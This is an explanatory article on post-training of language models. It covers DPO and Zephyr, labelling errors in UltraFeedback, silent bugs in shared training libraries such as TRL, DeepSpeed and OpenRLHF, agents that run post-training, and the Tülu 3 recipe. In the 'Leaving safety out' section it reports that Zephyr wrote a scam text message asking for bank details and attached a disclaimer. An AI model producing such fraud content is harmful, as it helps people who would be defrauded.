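At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some updates the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as it was at the start, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times as probable. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3. The sigmoid of 0.3 is 0.574, so the loss is about 0.55. If $\beta$ were 0.01, the same changes would give a margin of only 0.03 and a loss of 0.68, and training would push the model further from where it started.

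Each update computes the probabilities of two existing texts under two models, one of them frozen. Most of the savings over PPO come from not generating text and not keeping a separate reward or value model in memory.

Zephyr therefore learned entirely from answers by other models. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. This happened in *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, a version of the same training that used less memory. On held-out pairs, the average value of $\beta$ times the log-ratio was −0.86 for chosen answers and −1.53 for rejected ones. The model ordered 74 percent of the pairs correctly. The average margin was 0.66, and the average loss was 0.547, close to the worked example. A margin of 0.66 on every pair would have given a loss of 0.42, but the wrongly ordered pairs had much higher losses, which raised the average.

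### What Zephyr gained

Training took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors. The finished model went through one pass of SFT and three of DPO, with $\beta$ at 0.1. Tunstall and colleagues tested it mainly on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. In MT-Bench, the model answers a question and a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 rates the model's answer above one from text-davinci-003.

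Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, while Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model, which is ten times as large and was trained on human comparisons collected by Meta, scored 6.86. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 7.94 and GPT-4 scored 8.99. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr won 90.6 percent of the time and Llama 2 won 92.7 percent. Zephyr was much weaker than the commercial models in mathematics and coding. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 61, compared with 70 for Llama 2.

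The team also trained Mistral 7B in several different ways to find out which steps mattered:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (win %) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.76 |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65 |
| The same, then SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.54 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then three passes of DPO (final Zephyr) | 7.34 | 90.60 |

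Without SFT, the model failed to learn the chat template and would answer a question, then print empty turn markers repeatedly. Another round of SFT on only the top-rated answers lowered both benchmark scores, so the benefit of the preference data seems to lie in the contrast between better and worse answers. Tunstall and colleagues describe the gain from DPO as large on both benchmarks, but after one pass through the data the AlpacaEval score had risen by only 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.2. Most of the AlpacaEval gain came in later passes, when the model was already ordering its training pairs perfectly. That is normally a sign of harmful overfitting, but the model's scores kept rising.

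These results depend heavily on GPT-4, which scored the training pairs and then judged the tests, so a rank on this kind of leaderboard is rough evidence. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favor long answers and models trained on its own outputs. Cui and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against people's on 266 comparisons involving their own chat model. The overall win rates were close, 67 percent according to GPT-4 and 64 percent according to people, but on one of the three test sets they were 61 and 46 percent.

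Zephyr's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, is even less trustworthy, because the model trained on UltraFeedback, which includes all of the test's questions.

### Leaving safety out

Hugging Face's team aimed only at helpfulness and wrote that they had not considered whether the model gave harmful outputs or illegal advice. They said suitable safety data was harder to produce by distillation and left the problem to future work. Cui and colleagues had not deliberately added safety conversations to UltraFeedback either. When someone asked the finished Zephyr for a scam text message, it wrote one requesting bank details and added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes.

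The labels may even work slightly against safety. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 analysis, rescored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three automatic judges. The scores from two general-purpose judges favored the published choice 73 and 75 percent of the time. Those from a judge trained to rate safety did so only 45 percent of the time, slightly below the 50 percent expected by chance. This suggests that training on these labels is no substitute for safety training, which a developer who reused the recipe unchanged would not have done. It is not good evidence that UltraFeedback makes models dangerous, because the shortfall is small and rests on a single safety judge.

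### A recipe in configuration files

Zephyr's recipe was easy to reuse because the Hugging Face team published its code as the Alignment Handbook, a set of training scripts with a settings file for each run. Each file specifies the starting model, the dataset and every training parameter, including the learning rate, the number of passes and $\beta$. Repeating Zephyr takes two commands, one for SFT and one for DPO, on a machine with eight large GPUs. Other settings files use LoRA to run the same training on smaller machines. Anyone repeating Zephyr could read its settings directly, whereas Huang and colleagues had needed old code and an educated guess to recover OpenAI's.

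The files also changed after the team found a bug in TRL, the library that ran the training. The team searched for better settings and reported that one pass of DPO with $\beta = 0.01$ did about as well as the original three passes with $\beta = 0.1$. The paper and the current files therefore describe different runs that produce similar models.

Other developers changed parts of the recipe. *GEITje 7B Ultra* (2024) describes a Dutch chat model trained on Dutch versions of UltraFeedback and of No Robots, a set of 10,000 human-written conversations that Hugging Face had released with the Handbook. Researchers also used the setup to study DPO. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses Zephyr's data and its way of forming pairs, and points out that this is distillation from stronger models, with no direct human feedback. Sharing a setup makes the results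 of different DPO studies easier to compare, but any flaws in the data affect all of them.

### The scoring error in UltraFeedback

In November 2023 Argilla, a company that makes software for reviewing datasets, found a problem with the scores in UltraFeedback. When it sorted the examples by the score of the chosen answer, many of the answers with a perfect 10 were useless, and GPT-4's written critiques of them were scathing. The Argilla developer dvsrepo (2023) reported on GitHub, in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, that answers with the lowest overall score, 1 or less, had ended up with high scores such as 10. A model could therefore be trained to prefer the answer that GPT-4 had judged the worst of the four.

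To find the affected examples, a colleague used a program that rates text as positive or negative to look for negative critiques paired with scores of 10. This turned up about 1,800 examples, and Argilla later put the figure at roughly 2,000, or about 3 percent of the prompts. The count is approximate because the program made errors, such as rating a critique of an empty response as 99 percent positive.

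Zephyr had been trained on these scores. Its paper says the team selected answers by "highest mean score", which seems to mean the average of the four separate ratings, but Argilla found that the released training pairs used the overall score from the critiques. Tülu, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, had also been trained on UltraFeedback, though Argilla did not establish which score it used. GEITje 7B Ultra happened to be unaffected because the first version of its dataset was built without the scores, with GPT-4's answer always marked as the better one.

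Argilla reported the error to both teams and trained its own model, Notus, released on December 1, 2023. Argilla kept Zephyr's SFT model and recipe but chose answers by the average of the four ratings. The chosen answer changed in about half of the pairs. Most of these changes must have come from the new scoring, since the error affected far fewer examples. The differences between Notus and Zephyr were within the noise on both AlpacaEval, where Notus won 91.4 percent of its comparisons and Zephyr 90.6, and MT-Bench, where Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34.

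If replacing half of the chosen answers hardly changes benchmark scores, those scores could not have revealed a fault in 3 percent of the answers. Argilla found the fault by reading examples, which it could do because the dataset was open. If the same fault had been in a company's private data, outsiders might not have noticed it.

UltraFeedback's labels remained noisy after this discovery. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that an independent reward model ranked about 75 percent of the pairs in the same order as the labels, and that removing the other pairs improved both Llama and Qwen models on almost all benchmarks. People still use the dataset. *MAPES* (2026), a study of how to balance several values in one model, starts from the same binarized pairs, removes those with missing or contradictory ratings, and trains on 21,828 pairs.

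### Does imitation transfer ability?

Critics doubted that training small models on a stronger model's outputs taught them much. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that a model trained this way picks up the stronger model's style more readily than its ability. If they are right, quick comparisons will overrate the imitating model, because a fluent, confident answer looks correct to a judge who does not check it.

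Alpaca fits this description. Taori and colleagues noted that its answers were short, like its teacher's, and it tied with the teacher in their comparison while making up more facts. Zephyr's first version had copied a verbal tic from GPT-3.5. Preference tuning can show the same pattern. When Cui and colleagues applied PPO to their 13-billion-parameter chat model, its average win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose by 17 points, but its average score on eleven academic tests rose by only one point, from 63.3 to 64.3.

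Self-Instruct suggests one reply, since GPT-3 improved greatly after fine-tuning on data it had generated itself. Much of what a base model lacks may be the tendency to answer instructions, which a cheap dataset can supply. On this view, style is a large part of what users were missing, and imitation hasn't failed if knowledge still has to come from pretraining. Tunstall and colleagues accept that distilled models fall short of their teachers, but their experiments offer another reply, because adding comparisons improved benchmark results over imitation alone. It is hard to tell how much of that gain is ability, since GPT-4 both rated the training responses and judged the chat benchmarks.

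Later practice has weakened the general objection. According to Lambert on the Interconnects podcast, the SFT data for Olmo 3 came largely from outputs of Qwen and DeepSeek models. Such data now often includes long worked reasoning, which gives the student model far more to learn from than Alpaca's brief answers did. The objection still applies to training a weak base model on a limited set of short answers, which is what most imitators were doing when Gudibande and colleagues wrote.

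### DPO in 2026

Most leading recipes have dropped DPO and instead put human or AI preferences into the reward during reinforcement learning, but Olmo 3 still has a DPO stage. Lambert and Timbers, who both worked on Olmo 3, disagree about the reason.

Lambert thinks the need for DPO has faded. When a developer fine-tunes on another model's outputs, those outputs can be very different from what the base model would have written, which leaves small flaws that DPO fixes. The largest developers increasingly generate SFT data with their own models, so DPO has less to fix. He expects it to remain a good use of limited compute for a team starting from scratch, even if others look down on it.

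Timbers suspects that fashion explains some of the change. He points to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, whose developers kept an old-fashioned RLHF stage and saw large gains from it. He doubts that other developers tested rigorously before dropping preference tuning. Neither Timbers nor Lambert cites an experiment that removes DPO from a leading recipe and measures how much performance falls. Lambert's account explains why DPO survives mainly where teams borrow their data, but NVIDIA's result suggests that some developers may have given up gains by dropping preference tuning.

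## Shared training libraries and the errors they passed on

Zephyr's settings files could be short because TRL, Hugging Face's library for post-training, supplied most of the code. TRL reached version 1.0 on March 31, 2026. According to Hugging Face's announcement, *TRL v1.0* (2026), the library covered more than 75 training methods and had about 3 million downloads a month. Download counts include automatic reinstallations, so they are a poor guide to the number of users. LLaMA-Factory, another fine-tuning library, had almost four times as many GitHub stars as TRL but less than one percent as many downloads.

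Many people use TRL without having chosen it, because Unsloth and Axolotl, two fine-tuning tools with thousands of users between them, run on TRL's trainers (the programs that carry out each training method). Those trainers extend a more general one in Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model code. That general trainer can use DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library for training large models on many processors, and all of these libraries are built on PyTorch. Someone who writes a short settings file for Axolotl therefore depends on all of them.

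A program that calls a trainer usually specifies only a few of its many settings, and the library uses its defaults for the rest. For example, a fine-tuning tool might pass TRL a dataset and a learning rate but not specify how to average the loss. If TRL's developers change that default, everyone who installs the new version gets a different training run from the same settings file. A renamed setting usually causes less trouble, because the program stops with an error message. Hugging Face writes that such changes in TRL became "someone else's incident" before its developers thought of TRL as something other projects depended on.

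Version 1.0 therefore divides the library in two. The stable part includes the trainers for SFT, DPO, reward models, GRPO and RLOO (a close relative of GRPO). It follows semantic versioning, in which a change that would break other people's programs requires a new first digit in the version number. New methods go into an experimental part, which can change at any time and which users have to import under a name containing "experimental". A method moves to the stable part once enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it. This policy does more to keep programs running than to keep training results the same, because the usual rules of semantic versioning treat correcting a faulty loss as a minor bug fix, even if every model trained afterward comes out differently.

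A method's name does not specify these details either. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) notes that TRL alone offers several incompatible variants of GRPO. It also lists three defaults that differ between TRL and two other libraries, OpenRLHF and verl: how to average the loss over tokens and answers, whether to drop groups in which every answer got the same score, and how far one update may move a token's probability. Two papers that report training with GRPO may therefore have optimized different objectives. Even a small update to an underlying library can affect training. The paper cites a user's report that OpenRLHF's reward curves differed, with the same seed, between versions 0.8.1 and 0.8.3 of vLLM, the library that generated the model's answers.

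### The gradient accumulation error

For years, most of the common training libraries had a faulty default in gradient accumulation, a method for training on batches too large to fit in a processor's memory. A batch is the group of examples that a program processes before each update of the weights. For each batch, the program computes a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each weight. With gradient accumulation, the program splits the batch into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, adds the gradients together and updates the weights once. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch at once.

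Let micro-batch $i$ contain $m_i$ tokens that count toward the loss, with a total loss of $S_i$, and let there be $G$ micro-batches. The correct loss and the one that many libraries computed are

$$L = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{G} S_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{G} m_i}, \qquad L_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{S_i}{m_i}$$

The correct formula divides the total loss by the total number of tokens, while the faulty one averages the loss within each micro-batch and then averages those means. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2 and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1. The total loss is 20 + 90 = 110 over 100 tokens, so the correct mean is 1.1, but the faulty formula gives 1.5. In the faulty version, each token in the short micro-batch has nine times as much influence on the update as each token in the long one, so the model learns too much from short answers relative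 to long ones. If every micro-batch has the same number of tokens, the two formulas give the same result.

*Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael Han, 2024) describes an error that raised the training loss when a batch was split into micro-batches. It credits someone it calls Zhaofeng with first noticing the problem in 2021, and Benjamin Marie came across it again in October 2024. The Hans, who develop Unsloth, then trained a model with 16 examples per update in five ways, from one batch of 16 to 16 micro-batches of one, and the loss rose with the number of micro-batches. Other researchers had found the same gap with more precise arithmetic, which counted against the popular theory that rounding caused it. When the Hans removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves coincided, so the fault had to be in the division.

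They also offered a proof that the faulty loss is always too high, but it assumes that every text has the same total loss, so short texts have a higher loss per token. If the long micro-batch in the example had the higher mean, the faulty loss would be too low, because it would still be 1.5 while the correct loss would be 1.9.

The Hans compared LoRA weights from runs with and without accumulation to see whether the error changed the trained model. The distance between them grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of micro-batches increased, while rounding alone accounted for about 0.0068. The weights had clearly changed, but this did not establish that the model was worse.

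Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) traces the error in its own software to a default loss included for convenience with each language model in Transformers. The model computed this loss automatically whenever a program supplied the correct tokens along with the input, and Hugging Face's trainer used it, as did many others. The loss function averaged over whatever tokens it received, which was correct only when it received the full batch at once. The corrected version adds up the losses and divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch. Hugging Face had a fix for the most popular models within 24 hours of hearing about the problem, and planned to cover most of the others by the next release.

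Two weeks later, *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (muellerzr, 2024), by a member of the Transformers team, showed that the same error arises when training runs on several processors, because each one averages over its own tokens without the others' counts. An exact correction requires the processors to exchange their counts before computing the loss, which slows training. Skipping the exchange still gave losses very close to the correct ones, so muellerzr left the choice to users.

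### Two errors that weakened supervised fine-tuning

These posts dealt with loss curves and differences between weights. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) measured how such errors can affect benchmark scores and the conclusions researchers draw from them.

The usual way to train a reasoning model is SFT on worked solutions followed by RLVR. Mixed-policy methods combine the two in a single stage. One, LUFFY, adds an expert's solution to the model's own attempts at each problem during GRPO. Another, ReLIFT, alternates RL with SFT on the problems the model fails to solve. A series of papers reported that mixed-policy methods beat SFT followed by RL. Five of these papers used the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same set of about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

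Limozin's team found that two software errors had lowered SFT's scores in these comparisons. The more serious one was in DeepSpeed. To save memory on the graphics processor, DeepSpeed can keep the optimizer, the part of the program that turns gradients into weight updates, in the computer's main memory. The graphics processor accumulated the gradients correctly, but the code copied them to main memory only after the first micro-batch, so the optimizer never received the rest. If a batch of 64 examples were split into eight equal micro-batches, 56 of the examples would have had no effect on the update. DeepSpeed's developers introduced the error in September 2024. It affected TRL, OpenRLHF, LLaMA-Factory and any other library that used this feature in DeepSpeed's first two memory-saving modes.

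The other error was in OpenRLHF, which averaged averages just as Transformers had. According to Limozin and colleagues, this method came from pretraining code, which packs texts together until every sequence is full. The token counts then match, so the method does no harm. In SFT, the answers vary in length, and the method distorts almost every update. LLaMA-Factory and early versions of verl had the same error. verl's developers corrected it in November 2025, but OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory still had it when Limozin's team wrote, about 18 months after Hugging Face had fixed it in Transformers.

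To separate the two effects, the team ran the same SFT with each error corrected in turn, then repeated it in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed. They trained every version with three seeds:

| SFT code | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both errors | 25.8 | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Loss averaging corrected | 28.7 | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| DeepSpeed optimizer corrected | 35.1 | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
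| Both corrected | 34.9 | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl | 33.6 | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The DeepSpeed error accounts for most of the gap. Correcting the loss averaging made the training loss much steadier but added less than a point, which is within the variation between seeds. The total gain of 5.7 points is far larger than that variation and required no change to the data, the base model or the training settings.

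The team then added 500 steps of GRPO to SFT in verl. On six mathematics benchmarks, a slightly different set from the one in the table, the model averaged 52.2 after SFT and 57.0 after GRPO. The best published rival, SRFT, had scored 53.2. A shorter run, with 50 steps and a higher learning rate, reached 55.6. The team estimated that this run needed about half as much computing as LUFFY and 40 percent as much as ReLIFT.

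The result was weaker outside mathematics. On three tests of science and general knowledge, SFT followed by RL averaged 59.9, below the 62.5 reported for SRFT. The corrected SFT model without RL scored 52.4, below all five published competing methods. It therefore seems that training on worked mathematics reduced the model's general ability and that RL then restored most of what was lost. A developer who cares about general knowledge could still reasonably prefer SRFT.

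The gap was much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose base model that had seen little mathematics. SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 33.9 for SFT alone and 21.5 for the best mixed-policy method. After SFT, the model earned about 60 percent of the possible reward at the start of RL. The two mixed-policy methods that Limozin's team ran on Llama began near zero, so the model had few correct attempts to learn from. The software errors cannot explain the low mixed-policy scores, because all five of those methods ran in verl. The comparison is slightly uneven, since three of the mixed-policy scores come from papers that used a simpler prompt format. Earlier researchers had reported that Llama could not follow the full instructions, but it followed them without difficulty after correct SFT, so the faulty training may have caused the earlier failures.

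The team also did its own runs of LUFFY and ReLIFT on the Qwen model, but only one of each because they were expensive. LUFFY averaged 46.3 on mathematics, compared with 50.1 in its original paper. Limozin and colleagues argue that the gaps between methods are much larger than the variation between seeds in their SFT and RL runs. But LUFFY might vary more, and a single run cannot show whether the lower score was bad luck or a fault in the reproduction. The conclusion holds either way, since 57.0 also beats every score in the original papers. Nobody has tested whether a mixed-policy stage would help after a properly trained SFT stage. The experiments also cover only mathematics training on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

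### How several papers came to share a weak baseline

The five papers reported similar findings, but their SFT baselines were not independent. LUFFY ran SFT in OpenRLHF with DeepSpeed's optimizer in main memory, so both errors affected its result. Prefix-RFT, a later method, took its SFT baseline from LUFFY. ReLIFT ran SFT in LLaMA-Factory, which had the averaging error and could inherit the one in DeepSpeed, but it did not publish the exact configuration. HPT stated only that it had tried to follow previous work closely. Limozin's team assumed that the same errors applied to ReLIFT and HPT but could not confirm it.

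SRFT's baseline was also weak because its developers had used a learning rate ten times lower than LUFFY's and a batch twice as large. Limozin's team repeated SFT with SRFT's settings and got an average of 48.3, compared with 53.8 for LUFFY's settings in correct code. The poor settings lowered the average by about as much as the two software errors combined.

Reusing a published baseline is normal because it saves computation and lets readers compare papers directly. Here it meant one faulty result counted several times. The DeepSpeed error also biased comparisons toward the new methods, because they ran in verl, without DeepSpeed, while the baseline ran in software that discarded much of its training data.

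Nothing looked obviously wrong in a faulty run, since training finished, the loss fell and the model improved. Rerunning the same code would have given roughly 48 again, and the close agreement between seeds would have made that figure look trustworthy. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) points out that most reproducibility research tests whether the same code gives the same result, which provides no evidence that the code is correct.

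Comparing a library with an independent implementation can reveal faults. With the same data and settings, SFT averaged 53.8 in verl but 48.3 in OpenRLHF, which suggested a fault. Gradient sizes helped locate it, because OpenRLHF's gradients were far smaller than verl's when the optimizer was in main memory but matched them when it stayed on the GPU. However, two libraries can contain the same mistake. Before November 2025, verl averaged its loss in the same faulty way as OpenRLHF, so comparing the two would probably not have revealed that error.

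### When one fix reaches everyone

Nobody knows how many silent errors remain, because they are counted only after someone notices them. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examined 308 resolved bugs in DeepSpeed and two similar libraries, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI. The most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect behavior and failed installations. One earlier DeepSpeed bug was obvious because it made OpenRLHF crash during training. *Plumbline* (2026), a paper on how to validate training code, cites a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks, in which 24.3 percent of the bugs gave wrong results without a crash. The true share is probably higher, since users report crashes more readily than slightly low scores.

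Some mistakes are in the defaults themselves. Colossal-AI's code once set a communication buffer to "12T", which slowed training badly until the developers changed it to 12 megabytes. Other mistakes surface in a different library from the one that introduced them, as half of the bugs involving dependencies did in another study that *Plumbline* cites. These are hard to trace, because a user who sees a poor SFT score in OpenRLHF has little reason to read DeepSpeed's code.

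The same connections make repairs easy. Yu and colleagues found that 48 percent of fixes changed no more than ten lines. To correct the DeepSpeed error, Limozin's team moved one instruction so that it ran after every micro-batch. DeepSpeed's developers accepted the change, and users of TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory now get it when they update. Marie's report of the gradient accumulation error led, through Unsloth, to a correction in Transformers within a few days. If every laboratory wrote its own training code, each would make its own mistakes, and far fewer people would be in a position to notice them. Huang and colleagues' long list of implementation details suggests there would be many chances for error.

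A correction does not reach everyone automatically. Careful researchers often record the exact version of every library so that others can repeat their experiments, and anyone who installs those versions also gets the old bugs. Code that developers have copied or written separately needs its own correction, as the delay in OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory shows. TRL's developers deliberately duplicate code to keep each trainer easy to change, so they may have to make the same repair in several places. Large parts of GRPO and RLOO, for example, are nearly identical line for line. Updating a library also does not correct scores in papers that have already been published.

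On this evidence, shared code is still better than private code, as long as there is at least one separately written library to check it against. Errors in shared code could affect more than mathematics scores, because developers use the same SFT code to teach models to refuse harmful requests. A run with the DeepSpeed error could have left most of the refusal examples unused while appearing to finish normally. Limozin and colleagues warn that findings in other fields may be wrong for the same reason, but they did not test safety training.

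Even when the software is correct, users have to work out a good deal for themselves. Verma writes that the documentation for reinforcement learning libraries explains what a memory setting is, but not that 0.6 will work where 0.8 will crash. He also complains that researchers often present results from a single seed as settled, which makes a software error harder to tell from luck.

### Agents that choose and run training recipes

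Some of these choices now fall to AI agents, which are language models that can write code, run programs and search the web on their own. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gave agents a small base model, one benchmark to improve on, a single graphics processor and ten hours. The agents received no training data or starter code and could use any method. Across four base models and seven benchmarks, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2. The base models scored 7.5 without further training, and the versions post-trained by their own developers scored 51.1. Much of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to format their answers, since the base models scored 18.1 when they were shown a few examples first.

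The agents had complete freedom and chose the most familiar recipe. They all relied mainly on SFT, through either TRL's SFT trainer or the general trainer in Transformers. Rank and colleagues found one use of DPO and none of PPO across all the runs. Only Claude models used GRPO, always after SFT, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3 percent of tasks. Some of this uniformity may reflect good judgment, since the agents had little time and only one processor, which favors SFT.

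Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, found evidence that habit matters too. In 1,338 runs from the benchmark, only 74 of 3,557 transitions between training attempts, or 2.1 percent, involved a different algorithm, data source or sequence of stages. The rest were adjustments such as a new learning rate or a different chat template. The first choice of training method also depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually began with SFT of all the weights, while OpenAI's Codex usually began with LoRA or a similar method. This difference appeared in all 28 combinations of base model and benchmark.

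More information did not lead the agent to change strategy. Lim's team gave an agent a journal of its experiments, a collection of advice from common training libraries and a second agent that reviewed its models. With these additions, the agent closed 75 percent of the gap to the official model, up from 49 percent. But it adopted all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about details and none of the 21 about changing strategy. In one case it wrote a reinforcement learning program and never ran it. When a person told the agent partway through to switch strategy, it scored up to 17 points higher than when it continued on its own, so it could use other methods.

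Later systems push agents to consider more options. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives its agents summaries of more than 300 papers and has them change one part of the training at a time. It scored 39.0 on the same benchmark, against 31.7 for Claude Code running the same language model and 36.2 for Codex running the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. By its developers' count, it changed strategy in 37.5 percent of transitions, while Claude Code did so in 9.5 percent. These rates can't be compared with Lim's 2.1 percent, because the two teams defined a change differently and studied different runs. A system that selects its methods from well-cited papers is also likely to spread established recipes, even if it tries more of them.

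Another approach restricts the agent. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent prepares a menu of datasets, mixtures and settings, with SFT through LoRA as the basic method and GRPO as an option when the target is a single benchmark. A fixed program then runs whatever combination the system selects. The program is fixed because rewriting the training code for every attempt wastes computation and introduces accidental differences. Removing both the menu and the fixed program lowered the average score across six benchmarks from 45.3 to 34.5 on the smaller of two models. The arrangement makes attempts easier to compare, but an error in the fixed program would affect all of them.

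Agents seem unlikely to catch such errors, because a run with the DeepSpeed fault still finishes and raises the score. Hugging Face plans to have TRL print warnings that an agent can act on, for instance when the rewards within a group barely differ and GRPO has nothing to learn from. These warnings would catch many failed runs, but to notice that SFT had reached 48 when it should have reached 54, an agent would need to run the same training in a second library, roughly doubling the compute.

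## Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: recipes published in full

While developing Tülu 3, a family of chat models, researchers at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) noticed that models fine-tuned with their own library performed differently from models trained in other ways, for example on Google's TPU processors. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) attributes most of the gap to the faulty loss averaging in Transformers. The researchers switched to summing the token losses instead of averaging them, and adjusted the learning rate to match. As in Limozin's comparison of OpenRLHF with verl, the error was exposed by a second set of training code.

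Ai2 published this repair in November 2024 along with the rest of the recipe. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The release includes the training data for every stage, checkpoints after each one, the reward model, the training code, and tools for testing models and for finding test questions in training data. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 Instruct, its own assistant built on the same base models, with a long paper but without the post-training data. At the time, none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, had public post-training data.

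Tülu 3's training recipe is published in full, so outsiders can remove a dataset, train the model again and see what changes. When only a model's weights are released, they can measure how well it follows instructions but can only guess at the reason.

### Choosing the prompts

Lambert and colleagues begin the recipe by choosing prompts. They reviewed public datasets by hand and checked where each part came from. They left out ShareGPT, a popular collection of chatbot conversations, because the users who shared them online had not agreed to their use in training. To fill gaps, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write new problems. A model asked for thousands of math problems soon repeats itself, so each request included one of about 250,000 short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks. This produced roughly 220,000 math problems, 35,000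 programming problems and 30,000 prompts with checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs.

To set the proportions, the team first trained specialist models to see how well a model could do at each skill. They then combined the specialists' data and adjusted the mixture until the general model came close to matching them. The final SFT set has 939,344 prompts. Without the persona-based data, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of following such constraints, fell from 72.8 to 53.6. Without the math data, its GSM8K score fell from 76.2 to 64.1. Removing the safety data hardly affected the other skills.

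The random seed also affected the results. Three SFT runs of the 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed had average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and Ai2 kept the best. Someone who repeated that stage once could therefore get a model that scores two points lower, even if they followed the recipe correctly.

The team also searched the prompts for leaked test questions. Their program looks for runs of eight tokens that a test question shares with a training prompt. A question counts as leaked if such runs cover more than half of it, and a dataset counts as contaminated if it leaks more than 2 percent of any test. This method catches a math problem with only the numbers changed, but it can miss a full paraphrase. The team also tried comparing meanings, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same subject. They removed 11.3 percent of one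 public math dataset because it overlapped with MATH, a test of competition problems. They also used a version of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA questions that had made Zephyr's score on that test doubtful.

### What each stage changed

For DPO, Ai2 updated UltraFeedback's method, using GPT-4o as the judge and picking the chosen answer by its average rating, as Argilla had. Including some answers from Tülu 3's own SFT model improved the results, probably because the comparisons then covered mistakes the model itself made.

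The team also changed the loss. In ordinary DPO, the log-ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer can build up a large value from tiny changes. The length-normalized version divides by the number of tokens:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \frac{P_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{P_{\text{SFT}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \frac{P_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{P_{\text{SFT}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

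Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in the chosen answer by 0.02 and lowers that of every token in the rejected answer by the same amount. With ordinary DPO and $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is 0.4 if both answers have 100 tokens and 2.0 if both have 500. With the length-normalized loss and Tülu 3's $\beta$ of 5, the margin is 0.2 at both lengths.

Starting from an early checkpoint that averaged 55.7, the best run with normalized DPO scored 57.3, compared with 55.2 for ordinary DPO and 55.5 for PPO. The settings mattered at least as much as the algorithm, since normalized DPO fell from 57.3 to 53.4 when it was trained for three passes through the data instead of one. The team ran most of its experiments with DPO because a PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, while a DPO run took about four hours on one.

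The last stage is RLVR, a name that this project coined. It keeps PPO and the KL penalty from InstructGPT, but the reward is 10 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. The two smaller models trained on about 30,000 prompts, drawn from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH and from instructions with checkable constraints. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the team used only the 7,500 MATH training problems, since it already did very well on GSM8K and the constraint prompts had not helped much. They stopped after 75 steps because they had reached the limit of their computing budget. Its scores after each stage were as follows:

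| Test | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average without safety | 76.3 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 78.1 |
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 | 95.4 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 88.4 |
| MMLU | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 88.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 | 38.5 |

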